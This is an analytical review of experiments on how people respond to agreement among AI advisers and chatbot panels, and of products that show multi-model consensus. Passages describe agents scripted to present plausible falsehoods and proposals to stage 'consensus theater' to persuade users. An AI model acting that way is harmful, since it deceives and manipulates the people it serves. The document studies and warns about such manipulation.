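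Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups in which everyone learns whom to trust in this way. The agents made 1,000 decisions between two options, consulting one another and updating their trust after each decision. When the agents erred independently and had no feedback, they learned to trust the more accurate ones, although inaccurate agents were poor at judging which others were accurate.

The result changed when half the agents began biased towards one option and half towards the other. The two halves were equally accurate on average. With constant feedback, agents trusted both halves equally, but as feedback became rarer, they came to trust those who shared their bias. The split was strongest when the evidence was weak, because agents then relied more on what they already expected.

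In further simulations, the agents could revise their biases. The biases mostly faded when agents consulted others at random, even without feedback, but could persist when agents consulted those they trusted, even with feedback 80% of the time. When feedback was rare, the halves sometimes drifted to opposite extremes, each consulting almost only its own members. The agents are simple, but the simulations show that sensible individual learning can divide a group even when no one wants to avoid disagreement.

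Someone who compares chatbots without ever learning the right answers is in much the same position, because agreement is almost the only test they can apply. Suppose that two chatbots always give the same answer to yes/no questions and are right 70% of the time, while a third errs independently and is right 80% of the time. The third agrees with the other two on only 62% of questions, even though it is the most accurate.

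Because the third chatbot often disagrees with the other two, the user may conclude that it is unreliable and stop asking it, although it is the best of the three. When all three agreed, they were right 90% of the time. The remaining two always agree but are right only 70% of the time, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

### People also use good advice too little

Most research with the judge-adviser procedure has found that people give advice too little weight. They typically move their estimate only 20% to 30% of the way towards an adviser's. Jaquiery and Yeung call this tendency "egocentric discounting", and it is stronger when people are confident in their own opinion. Liberman et al. (2011) likewise report that people make larger errors because they fail to average their own estimates with their advisers'.

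If a judge and an adviser are equally accurate, unbiased and independent, averaging their estimates halves the judge's expected squared error. If the judge moves only a quarter of the way toward the adviser's estimate, the error falls by 37.5%, which leaves it 25% larger than averaging would. This gap shrinks as their errors become more correlated, to about 8% at a correlation of 0.5.

Some of this caution is reasonable. Participants know how they reached their own answer but little about the advisers, and may even doubt that the advisers exist. But people don't discount all advice equally. When Yaniv and Milyavsky gave participants two, four or eight opinions in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, the participants favoured those closest to their own. This fits the calorie experiment, in which disagreement improved people's estimates without making them more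 confident, while agreement made them more confident without improving their estimates. A person can therefore give advice too little weight overall and still be too impressed when it agrees with them.

People discount advice when they have an opinion of their own to protect. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) compared people who could make their own calorie estimate before seeing the advice with "blindfolded" participants, who could not. In all three studies, the blindfolded participants made more accurate estimates because they weighed the advisers' opinions more evenly, yet they were less confident. People who ask chatbots about something they know nothing about are in a similar position. Without a first answer of their own, they may make better use of good advice, but they also have nothing to weigh against a mistake that several advisers share.

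## Panels of one, three and five AI advisers

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used the judge-adviser procedure to test how people respond to panels of AI advisers. Their 348 participants, users of a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each made 50 yes/no predictions, first alone and again after seeing advice.

Each participant worked on one of three tasks. Some used details such as age, education and occupation to predict whether an American in 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, and the rest predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Before seeing any advice, participants were right 64% of the time on average.

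The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach a prediction by checking features of the case in sequence. Tsuchiya and Baba trained a random forest, a large set of trees that each learn from a different random sample of the same data. They kept 30 to 36 trees that were right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so a participant who copied any one tree throughout would have scored 70%. GPT-4o, a language model, turned the three features that most influenced each prediction into a short explanation. Participants with several advisers read the explanations one after another and had to pick out the features each one mentioned.

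### How to measure reliance

A person's final answer often matches the panel's because the two agreed from the start. Researchers therefore look at cases where the person's first answer differed from the panel's, or from the majority's if the panel was split. On a yes/no question, exactly one side is right in each case. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) sorts these cases by who was right and whether the person switched, and Tsuchiya and Baba use the same measures.

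Suppose someone disagrees with the panel on ten cases, and the panel is right on six of them. The person switches to the panel's answer on five of those six, and on three of the four where the panel is wrong.

- The switch rate is 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- The rate of right switches is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Researchers call this relative AI reliance.
- The rate of right refusals is 1 out of 4, or 25%. This is how often the person keeps a correct answer when the panel is wrong, and researchers call it relative self-reliance.

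The person ends up right on six of the ten cases. The switch rate alone can't show whether someone relies on advice too much, because a rate of 80% would be too low if the panel were always right and far too high if it were always wrong.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They also found that researchers use "over-reliance" in conflicting ways. Most would say that switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is appropriate reliance, but one scheme classifies it as "beneficial over-reliance".

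### Three advisers helped more than one, but five did not

Participants with three advisers were right on 73.7% of income cases, compared with 70.6% for those with one. The median score on dating cases rose from 64% to 68%. Both differences were statistically significant. The number of advisers made no detectable difference on reoffending cases.

Participants with five advisers did not score significantly better than those with one on any task, although the difference on the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064). Each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small gain, and the result doesn't show that five advisers are worse than three.

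The larger panel should have helped if the advisers had been independent, but calculations from the published averages show that the trees' errors overlapped a good deal. On income, participants' final answers matched a unanimous panel of three on 97% of cases, the majority of a split panel on 73%, and the majority overall on 89%, so the panel must have been unanimous on about two-thirds of cases. The same calculation gives 62% for reoffending and 54% for dating, whereas three independent advisers would be unanimous on 37%.

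These shares also give the correlation between the trees' errors. When three trees split 2–1, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so two income trees agreed, on average, in about 78% of cases (67% plus a third of 33%). Two independent trees would agree in 58% of cases, and two perfectly correlated trees in 100%. The income trees' 78% is a little under halfway between those figures, which gives a correlation of about 0.47. The correlation was about 0.4 for the reoffending trees and about 0.27 for the dating trees.

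Kohli's nine language models had an average correlation of 0.39, so panels of chatbots might overlap about as much as these panels did. Three income advisers were worth about 1.5 votes by the effective-votes formula and five were worth about 1.7, so the two extra advisers could add little.

Tsuchiya and Baba suggest instead that participants were confused when their five advisers were closely divided. But participants with five advisers did not rate the advice as significantly more confusing than those with one did. Fatigue is another possibility, because the group with five advisers had to read 250 explanations in a session meant to last about 50 minutes.

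The overlap was a by-product of how Tsuchiya and Baba built the panels. They did not vary it or tell participants about it, and they presented the trees as independent advisers. Their experiment therefore shows how people respond to agreement when they can't see how much the advisers overlap, which is the usual situation with chatbots. It did not test whether people would trust the agreement less if they knew about the overlap or if it were greater.

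### Unanimous and split panels

The number of advisers had no significant effect on how often participants switched answers overall, but whether the advisers agreed had a large effect. The table shows how often participants gave up their first answer when it differed from the panel's or the majority's.

| Task | One adviser | Three, unanimous | Three, split 2–1 | Five, unanimous | Five, split 4–1 | Five, split 3–2 |
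|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54% | 84% | 44% | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 33% | 56% | 28% | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 43% | 63% | 35% | 65% | 42% | 28% |

People were also less likely to keep a correct answer when the whole panel disagreed with them. On the income task, they kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60% of the time when only two were. The figures were 42% and 75% for the reoffending task, and 32% and 65% for the dating task.

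With five advisers, a single dissenter significantly reduced switching on reoffending and dating, but not on income. On every task, people switched less often after a 4–1 vote than after a 3–0 vote. They also switched less often after a 2–1 vote than after advice from a single adviser. The margin is the same within each pair, so if the advisers were independent and equally accurate, people should have switched equally often. These comparisons are between different groups of people, but they suggest that people react more to a dissenter than to the margin.

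Tsuchiya and Baba recommend showing minority views because dissent makes people reconsider, but this can backfire when the majority is right. When predicting reoffending, participants who initially disagreed with a unanimous panel of five ended up right 67% of the time. That fell to 37% when the panel split 4–1, because participants usually kept a wrong first answer.

These effects may not come from agreement alone. Tsuchiya and Baba did not control whether all the trees agreed on a case, and the cases with unanimous panels may have differed in other ways, for instance by producing more convincing explanations. Each additional adviser that agreed also gave another explanation, so people may have responded to the reasons as well as to the number of advisers.

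Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 6 before and after the advice. Confidence rose by 0.4 to 0.5 points on every task when three advisers agreed and fell by about 0.2 points when they split. Agreement among five advisers raised confidence by 0.3 to 0.5 points, no more than agreement among three. When one of the five dissented, confidence did not rise significantly, and when they split 3–2, it fell by 0.6 points on the income task and 0.4 on the reoffending task.

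Changes in confidence did not always match changes in accuracy. After a 2–1 split, participants became more accurate on all three tasks but less confident. After unanimous advice on the income task, they became more confident but no more accurate, much as in Yaniv and colleagues' calorie experiment.

Some of the extra confidence on income was probably justified, because people who see three advisers agree also learn that the case is likely to be easy. Participants had already done well on these cases before seeing the advice. Ratings on this scale can't show how much of the rise was inflated trust.

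### Social pressure and human faces

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that people followed the panels partly because of pressure to conform. In some of the groups with several advisers, participants who thought the AI was more intelligent than they were, or who felt more pressure from it, switched more often. They interpret the link with perceived intelligence as informational influence and the link with pressure as normative influence. They found neither link among people with a single adviser.

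This is weak evidence. Only three of the 18 correlations tested were significant. The largest was 0.48, between perceived intelligence and switching among people with five income advisers. It was 0.24 among people with one, and with about 30 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. Average ratings of pressure were also low, between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and did not differ significantly with the number of advisers.

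Participants' comments are more informative. One said that repeated similar opinions felt "pressuring". Another wrote of five advisers that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it", so at least some people took agreement among AI advisers as a sign that the answer was right. Tsuchiya and Baba contrast this with *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), which found that groups of chat agents increased the pressure people felt but not their sense of being informed.

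If social pressure mattered much, advisers who seemed more human might have had more influence. Tsuchiya and Baba tested this by giving 88 new participants three advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational style. They compared this group with the participants who saw three plain advisers in the main experiment.

The human-like advisers made no significant difference to accuracy or to any measure of reliance. On income, for example, people switched 63% of the time with human-like advisers and 64% with plain ones. In a separate check with 61 people, the human-like advisers scored 4.1 out of 6 for seeming to have a personality, compared with 1.4 for the plain ones, so participants probably noticed the change. But the groups were small, and the difference in switching on income has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

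Only two of 30 comparisons between questionnaire answers were significant, about as many as one would expect by chance. In those two, people with human-like advisers felt more in control of their decisions about income, and thought the advisers could save them more effort on dating.

### Did people rely on unanimous panels too much?

Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that unanimous advice led to "overreliance", but they also write that this overreliance contributed to higher accuracy. Relying more on advice can't be overreliance if it makes people more accurate. Judging whether people gave unanimous panels too much weight requires knowing how often the panel was right when people disagreed with it.

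The published averages allow a rough estimate. Let s be the share of these disagreements in which the panel was right. A person ends up right either by switching to a right panel or by refusing to follow a wrong one, so

accuracy = s × rate of right switches + (1 − s) × rate of right refusals.

When participants in the income task disagreed with a unanimous panel of three, their final answers were right 57% of the time. They switched to the panel's answer in 90% of cases where the panel was right and kept their own in 21% of cases where it was wrong. If s is the share of disagreements in which the panel was right, then 0.57 = 0.90s + 0.21(1 − s), which gives s = 0.36/0.69, or about 0.52. So the panel was right in about half of the disagreements, but participants switched in 84% of them.

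| Unanimous panel | People switched | Right switches | Right refusals | People ended up right | Estimated share in which the panel was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, three advisers | 84% | 90% | 21% | 57% | 52% |
| Income, five advisers | 88% | 99% | 20% | 56% | 46% |
| Reoffending, three advisers | 56% | 54% | 42% | 53% | 92% |
| Reoffending, five advisers | 67% | 68% | 58% | 67% | 90% |
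| Dating, three advisers | 63% | 59% | 32% | 57% | 93% |
| Dating, five advisers | 65% | 63% | 44% | 62% | 95% |

The estimates are approximate because the published rates are averages over participants, and some participants faced many more of the relevant cases than others. For instance, someone who never faced a wrong unanimous panel after answering correctly has no rate of correctly rejecting its advice, and so is left out of that average.

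The income result is still fairly secure. With three advisers, people switched in 84% of disagreements but ended up right in only 57%. At least 27% of disagreements must therefore have ended with a switch to a wrong answer, so the panel was right in at most 73%, which is less often than people switched.

If a person and a unanimous panel are each right 80% of the time, the panel is right in only half of the cases where they disagree. Something like this probably happened in the income task, where participants were already accurate on the unanimous cases and the advice did not improve their scores.

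The estimates for reoffending and dating are much less certain than those for income. One can also estimate s from the switch rates, since people switch either to a right panel or to a wrong one. For income, this gives 45% with three advisers and 42% with five, close to the figures in the table. For reoffending, it gives 96% with five advisers but only 50% with three. For dating, it gives an impossible 129% with five advisers and only 56% with three.

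The rates of right refusals are probably the reason. In the reoffending task with three advisers, their standard deviation was 0.51, about as large as it can be for scores between 0 and 1. Nearly everyone must have scored exactly 0 or 1, probably because few people correctly rejected a wrong unanimous panel more than once. An average based on so few cases is unreliable. But each participant disagreed with a unanimous panel about six times, so if few people were right more than once, the panel was usually right in these disagreements.

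Participants' scores also suggest that the panel was right in most of these disagreements. On both tasks, people became significantly more accurate after unanimous advice, so more of their switches were right than wrong. They would probably have gained more by switching more often. If the panel was right in about 90% of disagreements, people who always followed it would have been right in about 90% of those cases, instead of 53% to 67%.

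Stronger evidence that people gave the advice too little weight comes from results that aren't limited to unanimous panels. Across all reoffending cases with three advisers, when the majority disagreed with a participant, it was right about three-quarters of the time (the two ways of estimating s nearly agree here, at 76% and 73%), but people switched only 40% of the time. On dating, the median participant with one adviser scored 64%, six points less than if they had copied the adviser.

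The same study therefore suggests that people gave agreement too much weight on income and too little on the other two tasks. These two mistakes did not reduce accuracy equally. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define over-reliance as following an AI more often than a rational person with the same information would, and they measure how much accuracy people lose by it. When a person's answer and the AI's are equally unreliable, how often the person switches to the AI's answer makes little difference to accuracy.

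Income participants who disagreed with a unanimous panel were in roughly this position. Switching 84% of the time would make sense if the panel were much more reliable than the participants, but following it less often would not have made them much more accurate. They lost more accuracy by failing to tell good advice from bad, since they switched 90% of the time when the panel was right and 79% when it was wrong.

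Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they re-analysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI. The original researchers had suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

In the reoffending and dating tasks, people resisted the advice for reasons that had little to do with its accuracy. One participant in the reoffending task wrote, "I couldn't let the AI take responsibility", and another thought the dating advisers judged too mechanically. Unanimity partly overcame this reluctance. In the reoffending task, people switched 33% of the time with one adviser and 56% with three that agreed, which probably brought the weight they gave the advice closer to what it deserved.

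## Three chatbots in a group discussion

The advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels each gave one prediction and one explanation. Chatbots can also argue with the user, support one another and switch sides during a discussion. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, studied how people respond to agreement in that kind of discussion. Their 127 British and American participants joined a group chat with three agents, all running on GPT-4o.

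Each participant discussed one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one value statement, such as "Customers must always leave a tip at restaurants". They rated each statement from −50 (strongly oppose) to +50 (strongly support) and their confidence from 0 to 100, and repeated both ratings after each of four rounds of messages. The software assigned the agents' positions according to the participant's first rating:

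- **Unanimous opposition (41 people).** All three agents argued against the participant throughout.
- **Lone dissenter (43 people).** One agent argued against the participant and the other two took the participant's side.
- **Spreading opposition (43 people).** The discussion began with a lone dissenter. One of the participant's supporters switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

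### Agreement with no evidential worth

Three copies of one model offer little independent corroboration even when they answer freely. In this experiment, their agreement gave no evidence about whether a participant was right, because the agents opposed correct and incorrect participants alike.

Suppose a participant is 60% sure that koalas are not bears, and three agents say they are. If the participant treats the agents as independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time, their confidence should fall to about 11%. If they treat the three as one such adviser, it should fall to 39%. A participant who knew how the software assigned the positions would stay at 60%.

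The agents' arguments could still be informative, since an agent opposing a false belief could cite real facts. But Lee and Lee instructed agents that had to deny a true statement to present a plausible falsehood as true. The researchers measured how far people moved, not whether they ended up right, so we can't tell from their results how much of the movement was a mistake.

### Three opponents moved people in both directions

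The table shows the average change from the first rating to the last. A negative number in the second column means people moved away from the view the dissenting agents defended.

| Question and condition | Movement toward the opposing view | Movement in either direction | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, unanimous opposition | 16 | 39 | 22 |
| Factual, lone dissenter | 14 | 28 | 14 |
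| Factual, spreading opposition | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Value, unanimous opposition | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Value, lone dissenter | −2 | 15 | 11 |
| Value, spreading opposition | −2 | 15 | 11 |

Lee and Lee's main result is about how far opinions moved in either direction. After every round on factual questions, unanimous opposition had moved opinions more than spreading opposition had. The effects were medium to large, with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, ranging from 0.68 to 1.06. On value questions, the three conditions hardly differed.

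However, this measure counts people who moved away from the agents as well as people who moved toward them. The second and third columns can separate the two. With unanimous opposition on factual questions, total movement averaged 39 points and net movement toward the agents averaged 16, which works out to about 28 points toward the agents and 12 away. With a lone dissenter, the figures were about 21 and 7. Three opponents therefore seem to have produced both more persuasion and more resistance.

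The net movement toward the opposing view did not differ reliably between conditions. A lone dissenter moved people almost as far as three opponents did, even though the other two agents took the participant's side. The difference was 2 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so it is weak evidence against the idea that people simply follow the number of agents on each side. On factual questions, 19 of the 41 people who faced unanimous opposition changed sides at least once, compared with 11 of the 43 who faced a lone dissenter, but the rates of changing sides did not differ significantly across the conditions.

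Chance differences between the groups also affect the comparison. The lone-dissenter and spreading conditions were identical for the first two rounds, yet by the end of the second, the lone-dissenter group had moved 13 points toward the dissenter on factual questions, while the spreading group had not moved at all. The spreading group probably happened to be harder to move, which would exaggerate the contrast with unanimous opposition. Combining the two groups gives a fairer comparison. After two rounds, the 86 people with a lone dissenter had moved an average of 19 points in either direction, compared with 29 for those with three opponents.

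### When agents change sides

On factual questions, confidence rose by 28 points when opposition spread and by 14 when the dissenter stayed alone, a significant difference (g = 0.77). In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), a shorter paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee suggest that gradual convergence can feel like accumulating evidence even without new information.

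Most of that gap opened before any agent switched sides. After two rounds, confidence had risen by 18 points in the spreading group and 7 in the other. Over the last two rounds, it rose by another 10 points in the spreading group and 7 in the other, so the switches may have added only about 3 points. The switches may have affected opinions more. In those rounds, opinions in the spreading group moved 9 points toward the opposition, compared with less than 1 point for people with a lone dissenter. But the statistical analysis gave no reliable sign that opinions or confidence changed differently over time in the three conditions.

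It is also unclear what people became more confident about. They rated confidence in their own current opinion, so someone who rejected the agents' view and became surer of their own would also count as more confident. The shorter paper concludes that majority consensus "inflates confidence", but the supporting result includes decreases in confidence as well as increases. The average increase under unanimous opposition did not differ reliably from the increase in either of the other conditions.

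A larger experiment gives better evidence that watching an agent change its position can be persuasive. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) assigned 480 people in Japan to four equal groups. Everyone chatted with an agent that tried to persuade them to eat more healthily. In three groups, the agent also tried to persuade a second agent named Yuu, which began by raising doubts. Yuu gave in on the third of five turns in two of these groups and held out in the other.

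Participants' attitudes changed more when Yuu gave in than when it held out, and they changed most when Yuu gave in after first having a friendly chat with them. Participants also became more accepting at the moment Yuu gave in. The software made Yuu give in on schedule, regardless of the quality of the arguments, so its agreement was not evidence that the advice was sound. But Yuu also stopped raising objections at that point, so some of the effect may have come from hearing fewer counterarguments.

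### Suspicion of coordinated agents

Some of Lee and Lee's participants noticed that the agents' agreement might not mean much. One who faced unanimous opposition wrote that it "looked coordinated or scripted" and asked why nobody raised a counterpoint. Another complained that the agents kept saying the same thing and added nothing new. According to Lee and Lee, people who suspected coordinated pressure often resisted it and became firmer in their original view.

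Other participants found agreement reassuring or treated a change of sides as evidence. One said of the spreading opposition, "I felt I must have missed something." Another found the sudden shift confusing and went along with it without being fully convinced.

In the lone-dissenter condition, some people dismissed the two agents that agreed with them as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more independent. They were more likely to change their minds if the dissenter gave reasons they could check, such as exact years and definitions. This is a sensible way to treat advisers who might be repeating one another, but here the dissenter ran on the same model as the other two and had its position assigned in the same way.

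The ratings are weaker evidence that people trusted the dissenter more. On factual questions, participants rated their trust in the agents at 4.8 out of 7 in the lone-dissenter condition and 3.5 under unanimous opposition. Lee and Lee at one point interpret this as greater trust in the dissenter than in a unanimous majority. But the 4.8 is an average across the dissenter and the two agents who supported the participant, and the dissenter was rated slightly, though not significantly, lower than those two. People may have given higher ratings in this condition mainly because most of the agents agreed with them, as Pescetelli and Yeung's participants did when they had no feedback.

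The comments show that some users suspect coordination, but not how many do. The consent form had also warned participants that the study might place them in a majority or a minority, which gave them a reason for suspicion that users of an ordinary chatbot service do not have.

### More agents or more arguments?

Three opponents also make three times as many arguments as one. When all three agents opposed the participant, Lee and Lee told each one to agree briefly with the others and then add a distinct reason. These participants heard only arguments against their view, while those with one opponent heard two agents argue for their view and one against it. The conditions differ in the number of opponents, the number of opposing arguments and whether the participant had any allies. The experiment had no version with a single agent, so it can't separate these effects.

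Giving reasons can greatly increase the influence of even a single adviser. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. Some heard a synthetic voice, supposedly an AI system, give answers that went against the usual moral view. Others heard the voice add a sentence or two of justification to such answers, and others heard six people give such answers on a video call. A control group received no advice. Venerina and colleagues report that the voice with reasons influenced people more than the voice without them, and about as much as the six people did.

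If so, a few good arguments from one adviser can sway people as much as a group can. But the description of the conformity score is hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Venerina and colleagues say that lower scores mean more conformity. They also say that the scores measure distance from the control group's answers, in which case a low score would mean that people had resisted the advice.

Song and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the number of agents. Their 94 participants discussed with one, three or five AI agents whether public roads should be open to self-driving cars and whether violent video games contribute to youth violence. The agents agreed with each participant on one topic and disagreed on the other. Every group heard the same scripted arguments in the same order, either from a single agent or from three or five agents taking turns.

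When the agents disagreed with participants, three were more persuasive than one. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants' opinions moved 0.51 points toward the three agents' position, but 0.16 points away from the single agent's. The difference of 0.67 points has a margin of error of about 0.46. Since the arguments were the same, this is the best evidence here that spreading them over several agents makes them more persuasive.

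The experiment still does not isolate the effect of the number of agents, because agents in the larger groups praised one another's points, which a single agent cannot do. Some participants also recalled hearing during the discussion that the other agents all agreed, and one wrote that this "for a split second made me feel like an outsider". The experiment therefore measures the effect of several agents openly agreeing with one another, which may be larger than the effect of three separate chat windows giving matching answers.

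Five agents were not significantly more persuasive than one. Song and colleagues attribute this to reactance, resistance to a perceived threat to one's freedom to decide. Twelve people in the five-agent group moved away from the agents' view, compared with seven in the three-agent group, and some described feeling "cornered" or "ganged up on". Sasaki and Inaba cite an earlier experiment by Fujiwara and colleagues in which adding persuaders made people feel more alienated and persuaded them less. But Song and colleagues did not measure reactance directly, and groups of about 30 people are too small to show that five agents persuade less than three.

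NUS Computing's own account of the study, *When AI Talks in Groups* (2025), also says that when agents agreed with participants, larger groups of agents hardened participants' opinions more. The evidence for this is mixed. People with five agents moved further towards the extremes than people with three, but neither group differed significantly from people with one.

### Pressure without added credibility

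Three agents did not persuade people by seeming more reliable, at least by participants' own account. People in the larger groups felt more pressure to agree, but they were no more likely to say that the agents had influenced or persuaded them, and they did not think the agents knew more. When the agents disagreed with them, people rated the agents' expertise at about 5 out of 7, whether there were one, three or five agents.

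Song and colleagues point out that anyone can set up several agents on the same data, so the number of agents that share an opinion may have no bearing on whether it is right. Their participants may have understood this, since most recognised that the agents were AI systems giving scripted replies. Even so, participants' opinions moved further with three agents than with one. They did not report being more persuaded, perhaps because people can be poor judges of what influenced them.

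Felt pressure can't easily explain the whole shift either. NUS Computing reports that 3% of people with one agent felt pressure to agree, compared with 12% with three and 20% with five. The 12% is only about four people. Participants also gave their final opinions in a survey after the conversations, so they weren't answering in front of the agents.

Lee and Lee's results suggest that the type of question matters. Agreement can be a clue to the right answer on factual questions, but on questions of value, people can reasonably think that three chatbots know no more about their preferences than one does. This would explain why the number of opponents affected the size of opinion changes only on factual questions, and why Song and colleagues, who asked about social issues, found pressure but no added credibility.

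Song and colleagues' results for the two topics fit this explanation. Three agents moved people more than one agent did on video games and violence, which is partly a factual question, but not on self-driving cars, which is mainly a question of policy. With only two topics and such small groups, though, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The two experiments also conflict less than they appear to. On value questions, Lee and Lee's participants ended up 7 points closer to the opposing view when they faced three opponents than when they faced a lone dissenter. That difference is about 7% of the scale, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Song and colleagues found a difference of 0.67 points, about 13% of their scale, so Lee and Lee could have missed an effect that large.

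Both experiments paid participants a fixed amount whatever they answered, so people didn't have much reason to care about accuracy. Paying for correct answers reduced conformity in Franzen and Mader's version of the Asch experiment, so people with something at stake might resist wrong agents more. They might also take more notice of agreement if they believed it was good evidence. An experimenter could test this by paying for correct answers to factual questions and giving everyone the same arguments, either from one agent or from several.

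### Staged agreement

A company that wants to persuade its users can decide how many agents speak and when they agree. Song and colleagues suggest that a health app could make its advice more persuasive by having several characters present it, without adding new content. Sasaki and Inaba propose making persuasion more effective by adding an agent that gives in to the argument. The same methods would work for a political campaign or a product, and Lee and Lee call staged agreement in these settings "consensus theater".

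They also describe a subtler risk, in which a few agents introduce a plausible but false source and others cite it. A user who sees several agents repeat the claim may trust it more, although they all rely on the same false source. This is another case of single-source consensus, but software can produce it in seconds and hide its origin.

The experiments suggest two limits to this kind of manipulation. Five agents did no better than one, and obvious repetition made some people suspicious. A careful manipulator could get around both limits by using only three agents and giving each a different argument, as Lee and Lee did in their experiment. Telling users they are talking to AI would probably not be enough to protect them, because Song and colleagues' participants knew this and three agents still influenced them more than one did.

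## Ways to show users that models are not independent

Several companies now offer tools that ask multiple models the same question and report where the answers match. Nobody assigns positions to the models, so their agreement can be real evidence, but users still need to know how strong that evidence is.

### What current products display

The AI search company Perplexity launched Model Council in February 2026. According to *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*, the feature sent each question to models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. Another model then combined their responses into one answer that showed where they agreed and differed. Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026) reports that Perplexity's internal data suggested models vary in how well they handle coding, research and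 creative work. This variation is a good reason to ask several models, but models with different strengths can still make the same mistakes.

Microsoft's Researcher, an agent that writes reports from the web and a user's work files, has a mode also called Model Council. GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question. The user sees both, with a summary of where they agree, where they diverge and what only one of them contributes. Microsoft tells users that they can then choose an output "with higher confidence", but doesn't mention that the two models may make the same mistakes.

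Researcher also has a mode called Critique, described in Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, in which GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it. Claude reads GPT's draft before responding, so its approval shouldn't be counted as an independent answer. The review may still improve the report. Microsoft's blog post *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) reports that Critique scored 7.0 points higher on 100 research tasks than Perplexity's Deep Research, the best system in the paper that introduced the tasks. This compares two whole products, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the review.

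*The Star Chamber* (2026), a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a tool that sends code to Claude, GPT and Gemini for separate reviews. It labels a problem "highest confidence" if all the models report it and "high confidence" if at least two do. The developer calls the models "independently-trained" and has found that problems they all report are almost always worth fixing. That may well be true, but the models can also share an error by all missing the same bug, which the tool then can't show to users.

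The phone app OneAnswerAI accepts only information that a consensus of its three models supports, according to Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers* (2026). If two of the models make the same mistake, this rule could discard the third model's correct answer.

Thomson Reuters mentions correlated errors when it describes a three-model product that treats agreement as a sign of confidence and disagreement as a reason to slow down. It cites a 2026 paper, *Consensus is Not Verification*, which found that models' errors are highly correlated within and across model families.

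### Labels for what the models share

The simplest disclosure is a label such as "Two of these three models come from the same developer" or "All three models read the same web page". Developers' names are usually public, and a product that runs the web searches can record which pages each model received. The base model is harder to identify, because a company may build on another company's model without announcing it. Lee and Lee suggest also showing whether agents share tools or memory.

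If a panel has no such label, users may assume its models are independent. That would often be wrong for Kohli's nine models, since the models in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

Kohli also tested a panel of the best model from each of the seven families. No two of these models shared a developer, but the panel was worth 1.93 votes, compared with 2.18 for the full panel, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. A label would also have missed the Google and Writer models that Kim and colleagues studied. These models nearly always gave the same wrong answer, although no public statement linked them.

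A safer label would add, "Models from different developers often make the same mistakes." That is true of most panels, so it requires no measurement, but users still wouldn't know how much to discount the agreement.

### Counting sources instead of answers

When models search the web, a product can group the answers that rely on the same source. It would display "One health website, cited by three models" instead of "3 of 3 models agree".

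Grouping answers by source can change which answer looks stronger. Suppose three of five chatbots say that two medicines don't interact, and all three cite the same website. The other two say the medicines do interact, and cite two different hospital guides. A user who counts sources instead of answers would see 2–1 in favor of an interaction rather than 3–2 against.

To do this well, a product has to trace each claim to its original source. If three websites rewrote the same press release, a simple count of web pages would give three sources instead of one. The product also has to verify that each model based its answer on the page it cited, since a model can answer from its training and add a link afterwards.

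Grouping answers by source can also discard evidence, because several models choosing the same website can be a reason to trust it. Answers based on two separate sources may still not be independent, because two models can misread different pages in the same way.

### An effective number of votes

A product could display "9 models agree, worth about 2 independent ones". Its developer would have to test the models on questions with known answers to calculate the second number. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 questions, so this would take fairly little work.

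Users might mistake the number of independent votes a panel is worth for a measure of its accuracy. Kohli's panel was worth about two votes on both the main language-inference dataset and RewardBench, but its majority answer was right on 72.0% of items in the first and 92.7% in the second.

Kohli recommends caution when there are fewer than half as many effective votes as models. But this rule is much stricter for large panels than for small ones. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, they have k/(1 + (k − 1)r) effective votes, which is less than half of k only if r is greater than 1/(k − 1). That threshold is 0.125 for nine models and 0.5 for three, and a panel of two can never fall below half.

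At the average correlation in Kohli's panel, 0.39, nine models would be worth about 2.2 independent votes, or 24% of their number, which would trigger the warning. Three models would be worth about 1.7 votes, or 56% of their number, so they would not trigger it. A company could therefore remove the warning by dropping six models, even if the remaining three were just as correlated. Most current products use two or three models, so this rule would seldom warn their users.

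### The panel's record when all its models agree

A more direct figure is how often the panel has been right when all its models agreed. Kohli's results can be used to compare a bare count with one that includes this record:

> 9 of 9 agree.

> All 9 models agree. When all 9 agreed before, their answer was right 91% of the time. When at least one disagreed, the majority answer was right 63% of the time.

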